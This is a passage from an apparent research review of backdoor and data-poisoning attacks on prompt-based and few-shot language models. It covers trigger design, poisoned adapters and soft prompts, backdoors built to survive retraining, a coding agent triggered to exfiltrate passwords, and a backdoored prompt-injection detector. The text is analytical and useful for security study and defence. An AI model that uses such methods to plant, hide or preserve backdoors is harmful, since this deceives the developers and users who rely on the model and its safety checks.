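Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a smaller version of the model Xu and colleagues used, on 14 tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. Eight tasks consistently fitted the straight-line description, although the criteria were lenient, requiring the straight-line model to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning. On the SST-2 film reviews with 16 examples per class, a classifier built only from the pre-trained model's gradients reached 88.3% accuracy, against 89.0% for real fine-tuning. On classifying questions by type, it reached 56.0%, against 80.3%. They blame that task's template, a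 bare colon that gives the model almost no information about what to predict. Two large entailment datasets didn't fit the description either.

On some tasks, the two methods were within 3 points of each other with a template but as much as 16 points apart under ordinary fine-tuning with a new head. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) repeated the comparison for prompt-based training on one to 1,000 examples and found that the accuracies of the two methods rose almost together, with a correlation of 0.97.

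So the claim holds fairly well for tasks with a natural template and poorly for others. All these measurements used clean inputs, however, and a backdoor depends on what happens to triggered ones. With plain gradient descent, the approximation implies that training changes the output for an input x by a weighted sum of the terms

∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(xᵢ; θ₀)

with one term for each training example xᵢ. If the gradient of a triggered input has little in common with those of the clean examples, training will leave the backdoor almost untouched. Even a model that moves very little could lose the backdoor if the gradients overlap in the wrong way. An attacker who prepares the model can influence that overlap, and later attacks do so deliberately.

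### From trigger to label word

NOTABLE, the attack by Mei and colleagues, ties the trigger to words instead of an arbitrary vector. These words, which they call anchors, are words a user might choose as label words, or words with a similar meaning. They picked five anchors by hand for each of two meanings, positive and negative, including "good" and "yes" for positive. They found 25 more by training a simple classifier on the vectors at the blank and taking the vocabulary entries it scored highest for each class.

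They then inserted the trigger into 10% of the examples in a set of business reviews and a set of reading-comprehension questions, and trained the model to fill the blank in those examples with a positive anchor. Since the trigger pushes the model towards "good", "yes" and "harmless", the attacker can predict its effect on a sentiment classifier, a question-answering system or a hate-speech filter without knowing which one the user will build.

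On six tasks, the attack succeeded 90.8% to 100% of the time against BERT and DistilBERT, and accuracy stayed within two points of the untampered models. With only the hand-picked anchor words, the success rate fell to 70.1% on a dataset of abusive Twitter posts, and with only the searched anchor words, it fell to 67.8% on long film reviews (IMDB). A user who chose unrelated label words, like the "cat" and "dog" that Gao and colleagues tried, would presumably be harder to attack.

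Mei and colleagues also investigated where in the network the rule sits. BERT's embedding layer first looks up a vector for each token, and its encoder, a stack of attention layers, then combines these vectors into a representation of the whole text. They froze one part or the other while planting the backdoor, and measured success in percent after the user's training:

| Part frozen while planting | SST-2 | IMDB | Twitter |
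|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Embedding layer | 100 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| Encoder | 35.0 | 13.7 | 14.6 |
| No backdoor planted | 11.2 | 18.5 | 9.2 |

With the encoder frozen, the attack on IMDB did no better than adding the trigger to the input of an untampered model. Mei and colleagues conclude that the encoder learns to direct its attention to the trigger. That is plausible, but the encoder also contains most of BERT's weights, so freezing it leaves the attacker far fewer weights to change. They froze the layers during the attack and not during the user's training, so the experiment doesn't show which layers a user would have to retrain to remove the rule.

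The users in NOTABLE's experiments had plenty of data, although the attack is sometimes grouped with few-shot attacks. The listed training sets range from 2,490 examples for RTE to 10,000 for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. More clean training usually gives a backdoor more opportunity to fade, so its survival here suggests that it would also survive when a user has only 32 examples. This evidence is indirect, because a classifier trained on 32 examples may also connect label words to classes less reliably.

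The backdoor even survived ordinary fine-tuning with a new head and no template, where each of eight triggers succeeded at least 98.5% of the time on three tasks. A well-made backdoor can apparently survive larger changes to the model too, which weakens the idea that prompt-based learning is vulnerable because it barely changes the model.

On RoBERTa-large with continuous prompts, NOTABLE succeeded 88.0% to 99.9% of the time, while BadPrompt, the training-service attack by Cai and colleagues, succeeded 49.1% to 65.9% of the time. The comparison favors NOTABLE because users retrained the models, and BadPrompt is designed for users who deploy the returned model unchanged.

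### Whether BToP needs a particular template

Xu and colleagues presented BToP as a threat to any prompt-based classifier. Mei and colleagues describe it as much more limited, because it works only if users adopt hand-written templates chosen by the attacker. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* similarly states that the attacker "knows exactly the discrete prompt template used by the user".

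Neither description fits the published method. Xu and colleagues planted the backdoor using plain sentences with a word blanked out, and gave the attacker no access to the user's task. But their four templates were all very simple, and they didn't try automatically searched templates or continuous prompts. Mei and colleagues did try searched ones, with these success rates in percent:

| Task | BToP, hand-written | BToP, searched | NOTABLE, hand-written | NOTABLE, searched |
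|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 98.5 | 86.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Twitter | 93.5 | 76.9 | 100 | 99.8 |
| BoolQ | 80.1 | 15.3 | 91.3 | 92.3 |

The template clearly matters for BToP, but it is harder to say why because Mei and colleagues used a different set-up from the original. They used the smaller BERT, trained on thousands of examples instead of 16 per class, and applied a stricter definition of success, counting an attack as successful only if the model gave a particular wrong answer.

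The stricter definition could by itself explain much of the fall to 15.3%. In BToP, the user's training determines which label each vector receives, so a new template could bind the same vector to the opposite answer. If a trigger made the classifier answer "no" every time while the experimenters were counting "yes", the success rate would be close to zero even though the backdoor was intact. Xu and colleagues' any-of-six count would not reveal such a switch. A table of how often each trigger produces each label under each template would show whether the backdoor had disappeared or only switched labels.

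Mei and colleagues offer another explanation, that BToP is easily disturbed because it poisons the embedding layer. They seem to confuse two meanings of "embedding". In Xu and colleagues' loss, the word refers to the encoder's output vector at the blank, so training on that loss can change the encoder as well.

Continuous prompts don't remove a backdoor by themselves. The defence paper that misdescribes BToP also tested five other attacks on few-shot classifiers that used DART's trainable templates. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time in 24 of the 25 combinations of attack and dataset. The attackers already knew the task and its labels, so these results only show whether a backdoor survives adaptation.

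### What later training erases

Results from 2025 and 2026 vary more than the near-perfect scores of 2022 and 2023. Whether a backdoor survives adaptation depends on which weights the user trains, how much clean data the user has, and whether the attacker designed the backdoor to withstand later training.

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, planted backdoors in three models using one dataset and then trained them on clean examples from another. The table gives success rates for a rare-word trigger, in percent, first after full fine-tuning and then after training with LoRA:

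| Model | Film reviews (SST-2) | Product reviews (CR) | Grammaticality (CoLA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 77.6 / 99.7 | 43.2 / 92.6 | 99.6 / 100 |
| RoBERTa-large | 13.8 / 99.7 | 46.1 / 99.9 | 99.9 / 100 |
| LLaMA | 33.7 / 100 | 99.6 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

Some of the attack's successes on CoLA may be correct answers, because the target was label 0, which normally means "ungrammatical" in this dataset, and inserting a nonsense word into a sentence does make it ungrammatical. The two review datasets give a more informative comparison. On these, full fine-tuning usually weakened the backdoor, sometimes greatly, while LoRA barely weakened it.

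Luong and Chen explain the difference with a simplified model of one layer. LoRA leaves the original weight matrix W in place and adds a trained update, giving W + sΔW, where s is a fixed scaling factor. On a triggered input, W favours the attacker's label and ΔW has to outweigh it. The correct label wins once

s > (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of W and ΔW, or the most that each matrix can stretch an input. The term ρ_bd is the backdoor's strength as a fraction of the maximum, and ρ_eff measures how strongly the update favours the correct label, minus the trigger's interference with it. The guarantee holds only if ρ_bd is an upper limit on the backdoor's strength, but Luong and Chen introduce it as a lower limit. Suppose ρ_bd is 0.5, ρ_eff is 0.25 and W can stretch an input 20 times as much as ΔW. Then s must exceed 40, but users commonly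 set it to 1 or 2.

In BERT and RoBERTa, they found that the largest singular value of the update was far below that of the original weights in every layer. As they scaled up a finished LoRA update for LLaMA, the attack success rate stayed near its maximum at first and then dropped sharply. Very large scaling factors also reduced accuracy on clean text.

They trained on the benchmarks' clean training sets, not on 16 examples per class. With so few examples, full fine-tuning may offer less protection than it does in the table. Malladi and colleagues proved that LoRA of sufficient rank behaves almost like full fine-tuning when the straight-line description holds. If that carries over to triggered inputs, retraining every weight on a few examples could leave a backdoor about as strong as the one LoRA leaves.

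Adapters can also contain backdoors. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) notes that users often merge a downloaded LoRA adapter into a model after at most a quick check. Its experiments show that poisoned training data can reliably put a backdoor in an adapter.

In larger generative models, a simple backdoor tends to fade with further training but doesn't always disappear. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes an attack in which the length of the input triggers the model to leak its hidden instructions. After the user fine-tuned the model to classify news topics, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. Classification accuracy was 91.55%, almost the same as the 91.68% for a model that started without a backdoor.

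Two other groups compared plain backdoors with ones that the attacker had prepared for later training. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, planted a rule that made small models refuse to answer, then fine-tuned them on clean film reviews. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied coding agents, programs in which a language model edits files and runs commands. Their trigger, a comment in the code, made the agent send a file of passwords to the attacker. They trained the agents on 5,000 clean demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for fixing software bugs. Success rates were as follows, in percent:

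| Model | Plain, at release | Plain, after clean training | Prepared, after clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 87 | 4 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 46 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 100 | 20 | 76 |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion | 100 | 8 | 36 |

Almost all of the loss in the coding agents came from the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning changed these rates by no more than two points, which is too small a change to be meaningful with 100 test cases per condition. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, the attacker never saw the developer's training data, so an attacker can prepare a backdoor to last without knowing exactly how the developer will adapt the model.

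Both methods of preparation rely on the overlap of gradients. If L_b is the loss on triggered examples and L_c the loss on clean ones, a small training step of size η on clean data changes L_b by about

−η ∇L_b · ∇L_c

When the product of the gradients is positive, learning the clean task also strengthens the backdoor. Cui, Han and colleagues searched for trigger tokens that made the two gradients point in similar directions, while Zhan and colleagues kept the trigger and trained the model further before release. In the smallest model tested by Cui, Han and colleagues, the similarity (from −1 to 1) was 0.20 for a plain trigger and 0.60 for an optimised one. The formula can't be the whole explanation, because even 0.20 should have helped the backdoor slightly, yet the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 70%. Cui, Han and colleagues measured the similarity at the network's final layer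 rather than over all its weights, which may explain the discrepancy.

A user who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger can try to disrupt it with further training. In 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, Huang, Puri and colleagues (*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, 2026) installed a second, known backdoor in models that already had a hidden one. This alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Others survived fully or partly, and in some models the original trigger now set off the second backdoor's behaviour.

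Trying to preserve a model's existing skills can also restore a backdoor. When Cui, Han and colleagues further trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics and programming, the prepared backdoor's success rate fell to 67% and accuracy on film reviews fell to 81%. Mixing clean film reviews back into the training data, a common remedy for such forgetting, raised accuracy to 88% but also raised the backdoor's success rate to 100%.

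## Backdoors planted while the few examples are learned

Tampering with a training set of 32 examples is hard to hide because each example is about 3% of the data. Suppose an attacker picks ten film reviews at random, adds a rare word to each and labels all ten "positive". About five of them were originally negative, so the set now has about 21 positive examples and 11 negative ones. The classifier can fit much of this data by favouring "positive" with or without the rare word, and its owner will see accuracy fall.

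Cai and colleagues saw this when they tried four older attacks on RoBERTa-large with DART and 16 examples per class. On the SST-2 film reviews, BadNet, which inserts a rare word and changes the label, reduced accuracy from 93.5% to 73.8%. RIPPLES reduced it to 62.8%, and the other two attacks produced a classifier that almost always predicted the target label.

These attacks were designed for settings with many poisoned examples, so their failure doesn't show that a small training set is safe. An attacker might find a trigger that needs fewer poisoned examples, or an attack that doesn't depend on the user's examples at all.

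### BadPrompt

BadPrompt, the attack that Cai and colleagues designed for this setting, uses triggers that the model already associates with the target label. The attacker, a malicious training service, works in three steps:

1. The service trains a clean classifier on the user's examples. It then draws random combinations of a few words from the examples in the target class, feeds each combination to the clean classifier on its own, and keeps those that get the highest probability for the target label.
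2. It discards combinations that resemble the other classes. To do this, it compares the vector that the clean classifier computes for each combination with the average vector of the examples outside the target class, and keeps the least similar combinations, 20 in the main experiments.
3. It trains the final classifier on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples, while also learning which of the 20 triggers to insert.

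The training objective in the third step is

minimise over θ: Σ L(f(x; θ), y) + Σ L(f(x + τ; θ), y_T)

The first sum runs over the clean examples and the second over the poisoned ones. L is the usual loss, τ is the trigger, y is the correct label and y_T is the target label. θ includes the template's trainable vectors and the language model's weights.

To choose among the triggers, the method gives trigger i a probability proportional to

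exp(u · [eᵢ, e_x])

where eᵢ is the trigger's vector, e_x is the vector of the input, the brackets join the two end to end, and u is learned. Picking one trigger has no gradient, so during training the method inserts a weighted blend of all 20 and adjusts u along with the classifier.

The published formula gives every input the same trigger probabilities, although Cai and colleagues describe this step as choosing the best trigger for each input. If u₁ and u₂ are the two halves of u, the expression equals exp(u₁ · eᵢ) × exp(u₂ · e_x). The second factor is the same for all 20 triggers, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. Their code may compute something else, but under the formula, the step learns which triggers work best overall, and only the random noise added in training varies between inputs.

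The results below are for two sets of film reviews (SST-2 and MR), product reviews (CR), sentences that are either subjective or objective (SUBJ) and types of question (TREC). Each pair of figures is clean accuracy followed by attack success rate, in percent:

| Dataset | DART, no attack | DART, BadNet | DART, BadPrompt | P-tuning, no attack | P-tuning, BadNet | P-tuning, BadPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
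| SST-2 | 93.5 | 73.8 / 88.7 | 92.0 / 97.1 | 92.2 | 79.7 / 93.3 | 92.2 / 99.2 |
| MR | 88.2 | 69.8 / 94.2 | 86.5 / 98.2 | 86.7 | 81.7 / 99.8 | 85.0 / 98.1 |
| CR | 91.8 | 68.0 / 85.0 | 90.6 / 94.6 | 91.8 | 74.7 / 98.0 | 89.5 / 95.9 |
| SUBJ | 90.7 | 70.2 / 82.9 | 90.3 / 97.3 | 90.3 | 86.2 / 96.0 | 89.8 / 97.5 |
| TREC | 87.1 | 64.6 / 96.0 | 85.5 / 89.4 | 86.3 | 85.0 / 99.6 | 84.8 / 99.8 |

BadPrompt lowers accuracy by at most 2.3 points, a drop that an owner with 32 examples could not detect. The comparison is slightly inexact because the accuracies without an attack come from the original DART paper, not new runs. The figures also come from whichever number of poisoned examples gave the best result, between 1 and 10 on the two-class tasks (four on SST-2) and between 6 and 30 on TREC. Cai and colleagues report attack success rates above 97% on MR, CR and SUBJ with DART when only two examples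 are poisoned.

BadNet, the older attack, does much better with P-tuning than with DART. It practically ties with BadPrompt on TREC, and on MR it loses five points of accuracy instead of 18. The damage from crude poisoning therefore depends on the training method as well as the number of examples. Some few-shot classifiers are vulnerable even to an attack that needs no special design.

Cai and colleagues also tested BadPrompt with parts removed. Averaged over the five datasets with DART, the full method had an accuracy of 89.0% and a success rate of 95.3%. Without the second step, which discards confusing triggers, accuracy fell to 81.0% and the success rate to 81.8%. The loss was worst on TREC, where accuracy dropped to 68.1%. Replacing the learned choice of trigger with a random pick from the 20 candidates gave 85.2% and 80.8%, and always using the top candidate gave 84.3% and 87.1%. Both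 the filter and the learned choice seem to help, but the tables contain at least one error, because the random-choice results on SST-2 are identical for DART and P-tuning, down to the standard deviations.

Cai and colleagues omit an important control: they don't report how often their triggers change the answers of an untampered classifier. For a rare word this rate would probably be low, but BadPrompt's first step selects word combinations because they push a clean classifier toward the target label. Adding three words of praise to a mildly negative review might make a classifier label it positive without any backdoor. Part of the success rate could therefore come from the model's ordinary associations, which would also help explain why two poisoned examples are enough.

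The number of poisoned examples, two, matters less than it seems here because the service controls the whole training run. It could leave all 32 examples intact and add as many poisoned copies as it liked. A low count would matter more to an attacker who can only contribute data, but that attacker cannot carry out the third step, which trains the trigger selection together with the classifier. BadPrompt also assumes that the user deploys the returned model unchanged. Its success rate was far lower when Mei and colleagues let users retrain the model.

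### ProAttack

BadPrompt changes the labels of some examples, which a careful user might notice. *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ProAttack, a clean-label attack that leaves the labels correct and uses the template as the trigger.

The attacker puts most of the training examples in one template, such as a short statement with a blank, and some examples from the target class in another, such as a question with a blank. Every label is correct and every template suits the task. But the second template appears only with the target label, so the classifier can learn that the template itself predicts the label. If the target label is "positive", the classifier then classifies negative reviews in the second template as positive.

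Zhao and colleagues tested ProAttack on four models with 16 examples per class, or 24 for OLID, a dataset of offensive tweets. They used 4 to 10 poisoned examples, depending on the model and task. The attack succeeded at least 90% of the time in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters) on the MR dataset, where it succeeded 83.5% of the time.

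The number of poisoned examples makes a large difference. These are the results on SST-2, again with accuracy followed by success rate:

| Poisoned examples out of 32 | BERT-large | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.3 / 12.8 | 76.8 / 52.2 |
| 4 | 81.9 / 41.1 | 75.0 / 84.5 |
| 6 | 84.0 / 84.2 | 75.6 / 96.2 |
| 8 | 81.1 / 96.5 | 70.2 / 95.9 |
| 10 | 80.4 / 99.6 | 76.1 / 99.9 |

With six poisoned examples, ProAttack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-Neo on SST-2, OLID, TREC and CoLA (the grammaticality task), according to the paper's table. The paper's text lists MR instead of CoLA, but the success rate on MR was only 63.8%. The MR rate fell from 63.4% with two poisoned examples to 48.4% with four, then rose again with six, so a single figure from this experiment is not very reliable.

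With few examples, the backdoor clearly lowers BERT's accuracy. With two poisoned examples, BERT is as accurate as an untampered classifier with a template (88.1%), but the attack hardly works. With eight, the attack works, but accuracy is seven points lower. When Zhao and colleagues instead poisoned 1,000 of the 6,920 examples in the full SST-2 training set, the smaller BERT lost no accuracy and the attack succeeded every time. A likely reason is that eight poisoned examples put a template that reveals the label on half of the 16 positive reviews, so the model learns less about positive reviews from their text. A large dataset still has many positive reviews without that template.

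### Why clean accuracy sometimes rises

Zhao and colleagues also report that accuracy improved significantly in the few-shot experiments, even though the attack uses up scarce data. However, accuracy improved on average only relative to one of their two untampered classifiers, the one without a template. The backdoored classifier was more accurate than that one in 15 of 20 cases, and by an average of 5.9 points over all 20. Compared with the untampered classifier that used a template, it was less accurate in 14 of 20 cases, and by an average of 2.6 points over all 20.

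The first comparison mostly measures the benefit of having a template, because RoBERTa-large scored 50.2% on SST-2 without one, which is no better than guessing. The second comparison is the relevant one for an owner who expected a prompted classifier without a backdoor.

In the remaining six cases, the backdoored classifier beat even the untampered one with a template. Three of these are on CoLA, where the backdoored models scored between 68.7% and 70.4%. About 69% of the sentences in CoLA's standard validation set are grammatical, so a classifier that labels every sentence grammatical would score about the same. If "grammatical" was the target label, that classifier would also have an attack success rate of 100%, as two of these three models did. The apparent improvement may therefore come from a classifier whose output barely depends on its input. Two other cases are on TREC, with gains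 of 3.2 and 0.4 points. Both gains could be chance, since they are smaller than the variation Gao and colleagues found between draws of the training data.

These classifiers may not be strictly prompt-based either. Zhao and colleagues describe passing the language model's output vector through an additional layer to get class probabilities, which is closer to ordinary fine-tuning with a template added to the text. The experiment is still good evidence that a template can act as a trigger, but it is weaker evidence about classifiers that take their answer from the word the model predicts for the blank.

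### Triggers that fire too easily

ProAttack's trigger is an ordinary phrase, so users may set it off by accident. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Arising from Contrast*, planted the backdoor in BERT with a question about sentiment as the trigger, then tried four similar wordings. The real trigger succeeded 99.8% of the time on SST-2, and the similar wordings between 77.5% and 99.0% of the time. An untampered model gave the target label for at most 11.2% of the same inputs. An owner who rewords the template would probably notice that something is wrong.

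An attacker can make the trigger more specific by adding examples that contain only part of it. These examples come from every class and keep their correct labels, so the model learns to ignore partial triggers. In a few-shot test, this reduced the false trigger rate from 91.2% to 17.2%, but it also weakened the backdoor, cutting its success rate from 97.0% to 40.4%.

Xie and colleagues explain the weakness by what the model has to learn. In a clean-label attack, the text of a poisoned example already supports its label. A glowing review labelled "positive" gives the model little reason to pay attention to the template. Their attack, contrastive shortcut injection, therefore poisons the examples in the target class that support their label least. It trains a clean classifier and computes for each example

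ΔL(x) = L_t(x) − average of L_c(x) over the other classes c

where L_t and L_c are the classifier's raw scores for the target class and for another class. The attacker inserts the trigger into the examples with the lowest ΔL. A second component uses a language model to propose trigger phrases and keeps those that push the classifier hardest towards the target label.

In the few-shot test, the complete attack reached a success rate of 100% with a false trigger rate of 12.0%. Its accuracy was 76.2%, compared with 77.3% for the original ProAttack. Choosing better examples raised the success rate only from 40.4% to 53.3%, whereas a version with the designed trigger reached 85.5%. With the full training set, choosing better examples was more effective, reaching 77.3% compared with 55.8% for the designed trigger. Xie and colleagues suggest that a tiny dataset has too few weak examples to choose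 from, while a designed trigger can exploit what the model learned in pre-training.

BadPrompt also relies on triggers that the model is already inclined to follow. Having few training examples seems to favour such attacks, and their triggers are the hardest to tell apart from the model's natural weaknesses.

An owner can check for ProAttack without special tools by sorting the training examples by template and seeing whether any wording occurs with only one label. This is easy with 32 examples, but it works only if the owner sees the data after the templates have been added.

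### Soft prompts and adapters made by strangers

Someone with few examples has good reason to download a trained component instead of training their own. The component's maker may have had thousands of examples, so the user's small dataset does not limit the attack.

Poisoned prompt tuning, which Du and colleagues proposed in 2022, hides the backdoor in a soft prompt. According to the survey *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (2024), the attacker trains the prompt's vectors so that a trigger word leads to the target label whenever a language model loads that prompt. The language model itself can be unmodified, so comparing its weights with the official release would not reveal the backdoor. Reading the prompt's vectors would not reveal it either, because they don't correspond to words. The backdoor disappears when the user removes the prompt.

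In *PoisonPrompt*, Yao, Lou and Qin (2023) extended the idea to prompts made of words. They attacked three prompting methods on six datasets and three language models. According to the survey, their method optimises the prompt for the user's task and the backdoor together, so that the prompt still performs well on clean inputs.

More recent experiments concern LoRA adapters. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* describes a classifier, built on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, that detects prompt injections (text written to hijack an AI system's instructions). The trigger makes it call an injection harmless. The experiment kept all 546 clean training examples and added poisoned ones, with these average results:

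| Poisoned examples added | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 96.6 |
| 15 | 31.1 | 94.5 |
| 20 | 72.8 | 96.3 |
| 25 | 100 | 95.7 |

The rows for 10 and 25 each come from one run, and the other rows each come from three. Accuracy barely changes, partly because the attack adds to the clean data instead of replacing it.

The threshold of about 25 poisoned examples depends on the set-up. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 58% success with five poisoned examples and close to 100% with 15. On the smaller model, a longer trigger made of common words averaged 79.4% with 25 examples, and a smaller adapter (rank 8 instead of 16) averaged 52.8%. As with ProAttack, the trigger was less specific than intended. It was a citation of a section of a particular internet standard, but any citation from the same series of standards set off the backdoor 96% of the time.

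Here the attacker makes the adapter and can use as many poisoned examples as necessary. The threshold matters more when an honest maker trains on data that someone else has tampered with.

### How many poisoned examples an attack needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data, which researchers had used to describe the strength of an attack. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted documents in which a trigger is followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made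 up 0.00016% of the training text.

They found the same pattern when fine-tuning existing models. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to answer in German after a trigger, more than 80% of the time, once the data contained between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. It made little difference whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The curve they fitted to these results is

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

for n training examples, of which β are poisoned. By this formula, growing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about five, whatever success rate the attacker wants.

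Because the number of poisoned examples an attack needs is nearly constant, companies that train on large datasets can't protect themselves by adding clean data. For someone with only 32 examples, the same finding is, if anything, reassuring. Extending the formula down to 32, far outside the range that Souly and colleagues tested, lowers the number needed by only about eight compared with a dataset of 1,000. An attack that needs 50 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 would therefore still need about 42, which is more than the whole training set of 32.

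Yet BadPrompt reportedly works with two. The number is apparently constant only while everything except the amount of clean data stays the same, and it varies enormously between set-ups:

| Work | What the model was trained on | What the trigger does | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | 32 examples | Changes a label | 2 on three datasets |
| Zhao and colleagues | 32 to 96 examples, correctly labelled | Changes a label | 6 on four datasets (GPT-Neo) |
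| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | 546 examples | Changes a label | About 25 |
| Souly and colleagues | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | Switches the answer to German | 50 to 90 |
| Souly and colleagues | 6 to 260 billion tokens of text | Produces gibberish | 250 or fewer, but more than 100 |

Part of the variation comes from how often the models see each example. Souly and colleagues showed their fine-tuned models each example once, while Cai and colleagues trained their clean few-shot classifiers for 20 or 30 passes over the data. If they trained the backdoored ones for as long, two poisoned examples amount to at least 40 exposures, which isn't far from 50. The learning rate matters too. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising it 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20, a much larger effect than adding clean data had.

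The behaviour being planted also matters, because teaching an agent to take a hidden action is a larger change than making a model choose between two labels it already uses. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to plant an unwanted tool call in an agent based on a model with 4 billion parameters. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), 2,500 poisoned documents were not enough to plant a backdoor in an agent during pre-training. After all the later training stages, the trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each.

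The figure of 250 documents therefore shouldn't be applied to few-shot classifiers. It does suggest that people outside the company that trains a model could tamper with its pre-training by publishing a modest amount of text on the web. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether such a backdoor could change a class label or survive prompt-based fine-tuning. They did find that later training on examples of the correct behaviour almost completely removed a different backdoor.

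### Which examples, and what surrounds them

Two attacks with the same number of poisoned examples can differ greatly in strength. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model in three backdoor settings, keeping the trigger, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed. The success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples they poisoned. The effects of single examples don't simply add up, because two strong examples may teach the model the same thing. Their method therefore uses a few hundred trial runs to train a second model that predicts the strength of whole sets, then tests only the most promising sets. It beat the best methods that score examples individually by an average of 30 points.

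In a large dataset, an attacker searching for the best examples to poison can try only a tiny fraction of the possible sets, since there are about 10²¹ ways to choose 9 examples out of 900. But there are only 496 ways to choose 2 out of 32, and training a small classifier on 32 examples takes little compute, so a malicious training service could try every pair. Although Xie and colleagues found that a small dataset gives the attacker fewer good examples to choose from, it also makes finding the best of them practical. Published success rates for randomly chosen examples may therefore understate the danger from an attacker who can see the data and repeat the training.

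Clean data can also strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the trained model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

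They suggest that the model cannot tell from the poisoned lists alone whether the German goes with the name or with the task of continuing numbers. The ordinary lists settle this, because they contain the task without the name. Their simplified model of the effect gives the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out as

1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

for n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, with c much larger than a. The value q is 1 if the clean examples match the poisoned ones in everything but the trigger, and 0 if they are unrelated. With no clean data, the last term is c/a, which is large, and the result is close to zero. With plenty of matching clean data, the last term almost vanishes and the number of poisoned examples sets the limit. In the experiment, about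 500 were necessary even with 100,000 clean lists.

An image classifier showed the same effect with wrong labels, a closer parallel to text classification. Clarke and colleagues added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The patch made the classifier classify other digits as "7" only 9.8% of the time. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%.

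Few-shot training sets usually contain some of this contrast already. In BadPrompt's set of 32, up to 30 reviews show the task without the trigger, and in ProAttack the examples with the other template do the same. The finding is more relevant to a user who tests a stranger's extra examples by training on them separately. The backdoor could stay hidden in that test and then appear when the user mixes those examples with similar clean ones. Clarke and colleagues showed this with hundreds or thousands of poisoned examples, but nobody has yet shown it with a few dozen.

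## Misleading a clean model through its input or its template

An attacker with no access to training can still exploit weaknesses in a clean model. Many classifiers are built on the same public model, so a phrase that confuses that model might also mislead classifiers the attacker has never seen. Xu and colleagues tested this in 2022 with AToP ("Adversarial Triggers on Prompt-based Learning"), an attack that needs only the model's published weights and some plain text.

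### Searching for a phrase that spoils the blank

AToP looks for a short phrase t that makes the model worse at guessing blanked-out words. The attacker takes 512 passages from Wikipedia, blanks out a word in each, inserts t nearby and tries to minimise

L(t) = average of log p(correct word | passage with t inserted)

RoBERTa's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so nobody can try every five-token phrase. The search changes one token at a time and uses the gradient of L to estimate which replacements are worth trying. Replacing a token whose input vector is e_a with one whose vector is e_b changes L by roughly

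(e_b − e_a) · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient at e_a. A single gradient is enough to rank the whole vocabulary for that position. The estimate is crude, so the search then runs the model on the most promising replacements, keeps the five phrases with the lowest measured L, and moves on to the next token. This is a beam search, which carries several candidates forward at each step instead of one.

In a prompt-based classifier, the template comes either before or after the input. Xu and colleagues imitated both arrangements by blanking words near the start or end of a passage and placing the trigger phrase between the blanks and the rest of the text. For their position-sensitive triggers, they searched for phrases separately in each arrangement and used the ones that matched the classifier's template.

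The table gives the average success rate, in percent, over the six tasks. An attack counts as successful if any of three phrases changes a correct prediction.

| Phrases | Prompted RoBERTa-large | Prompted BERT-large | Fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, no template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three random words | 12.4 | Not tested | 4.8 |
| Three searched tokens | 36.0 | 38.7 | 4.0 |
| Five random words | 17.7 | Not tested | 7.0 |
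| Five searched tokens | 49.9 | 41.3 | 9.3 |

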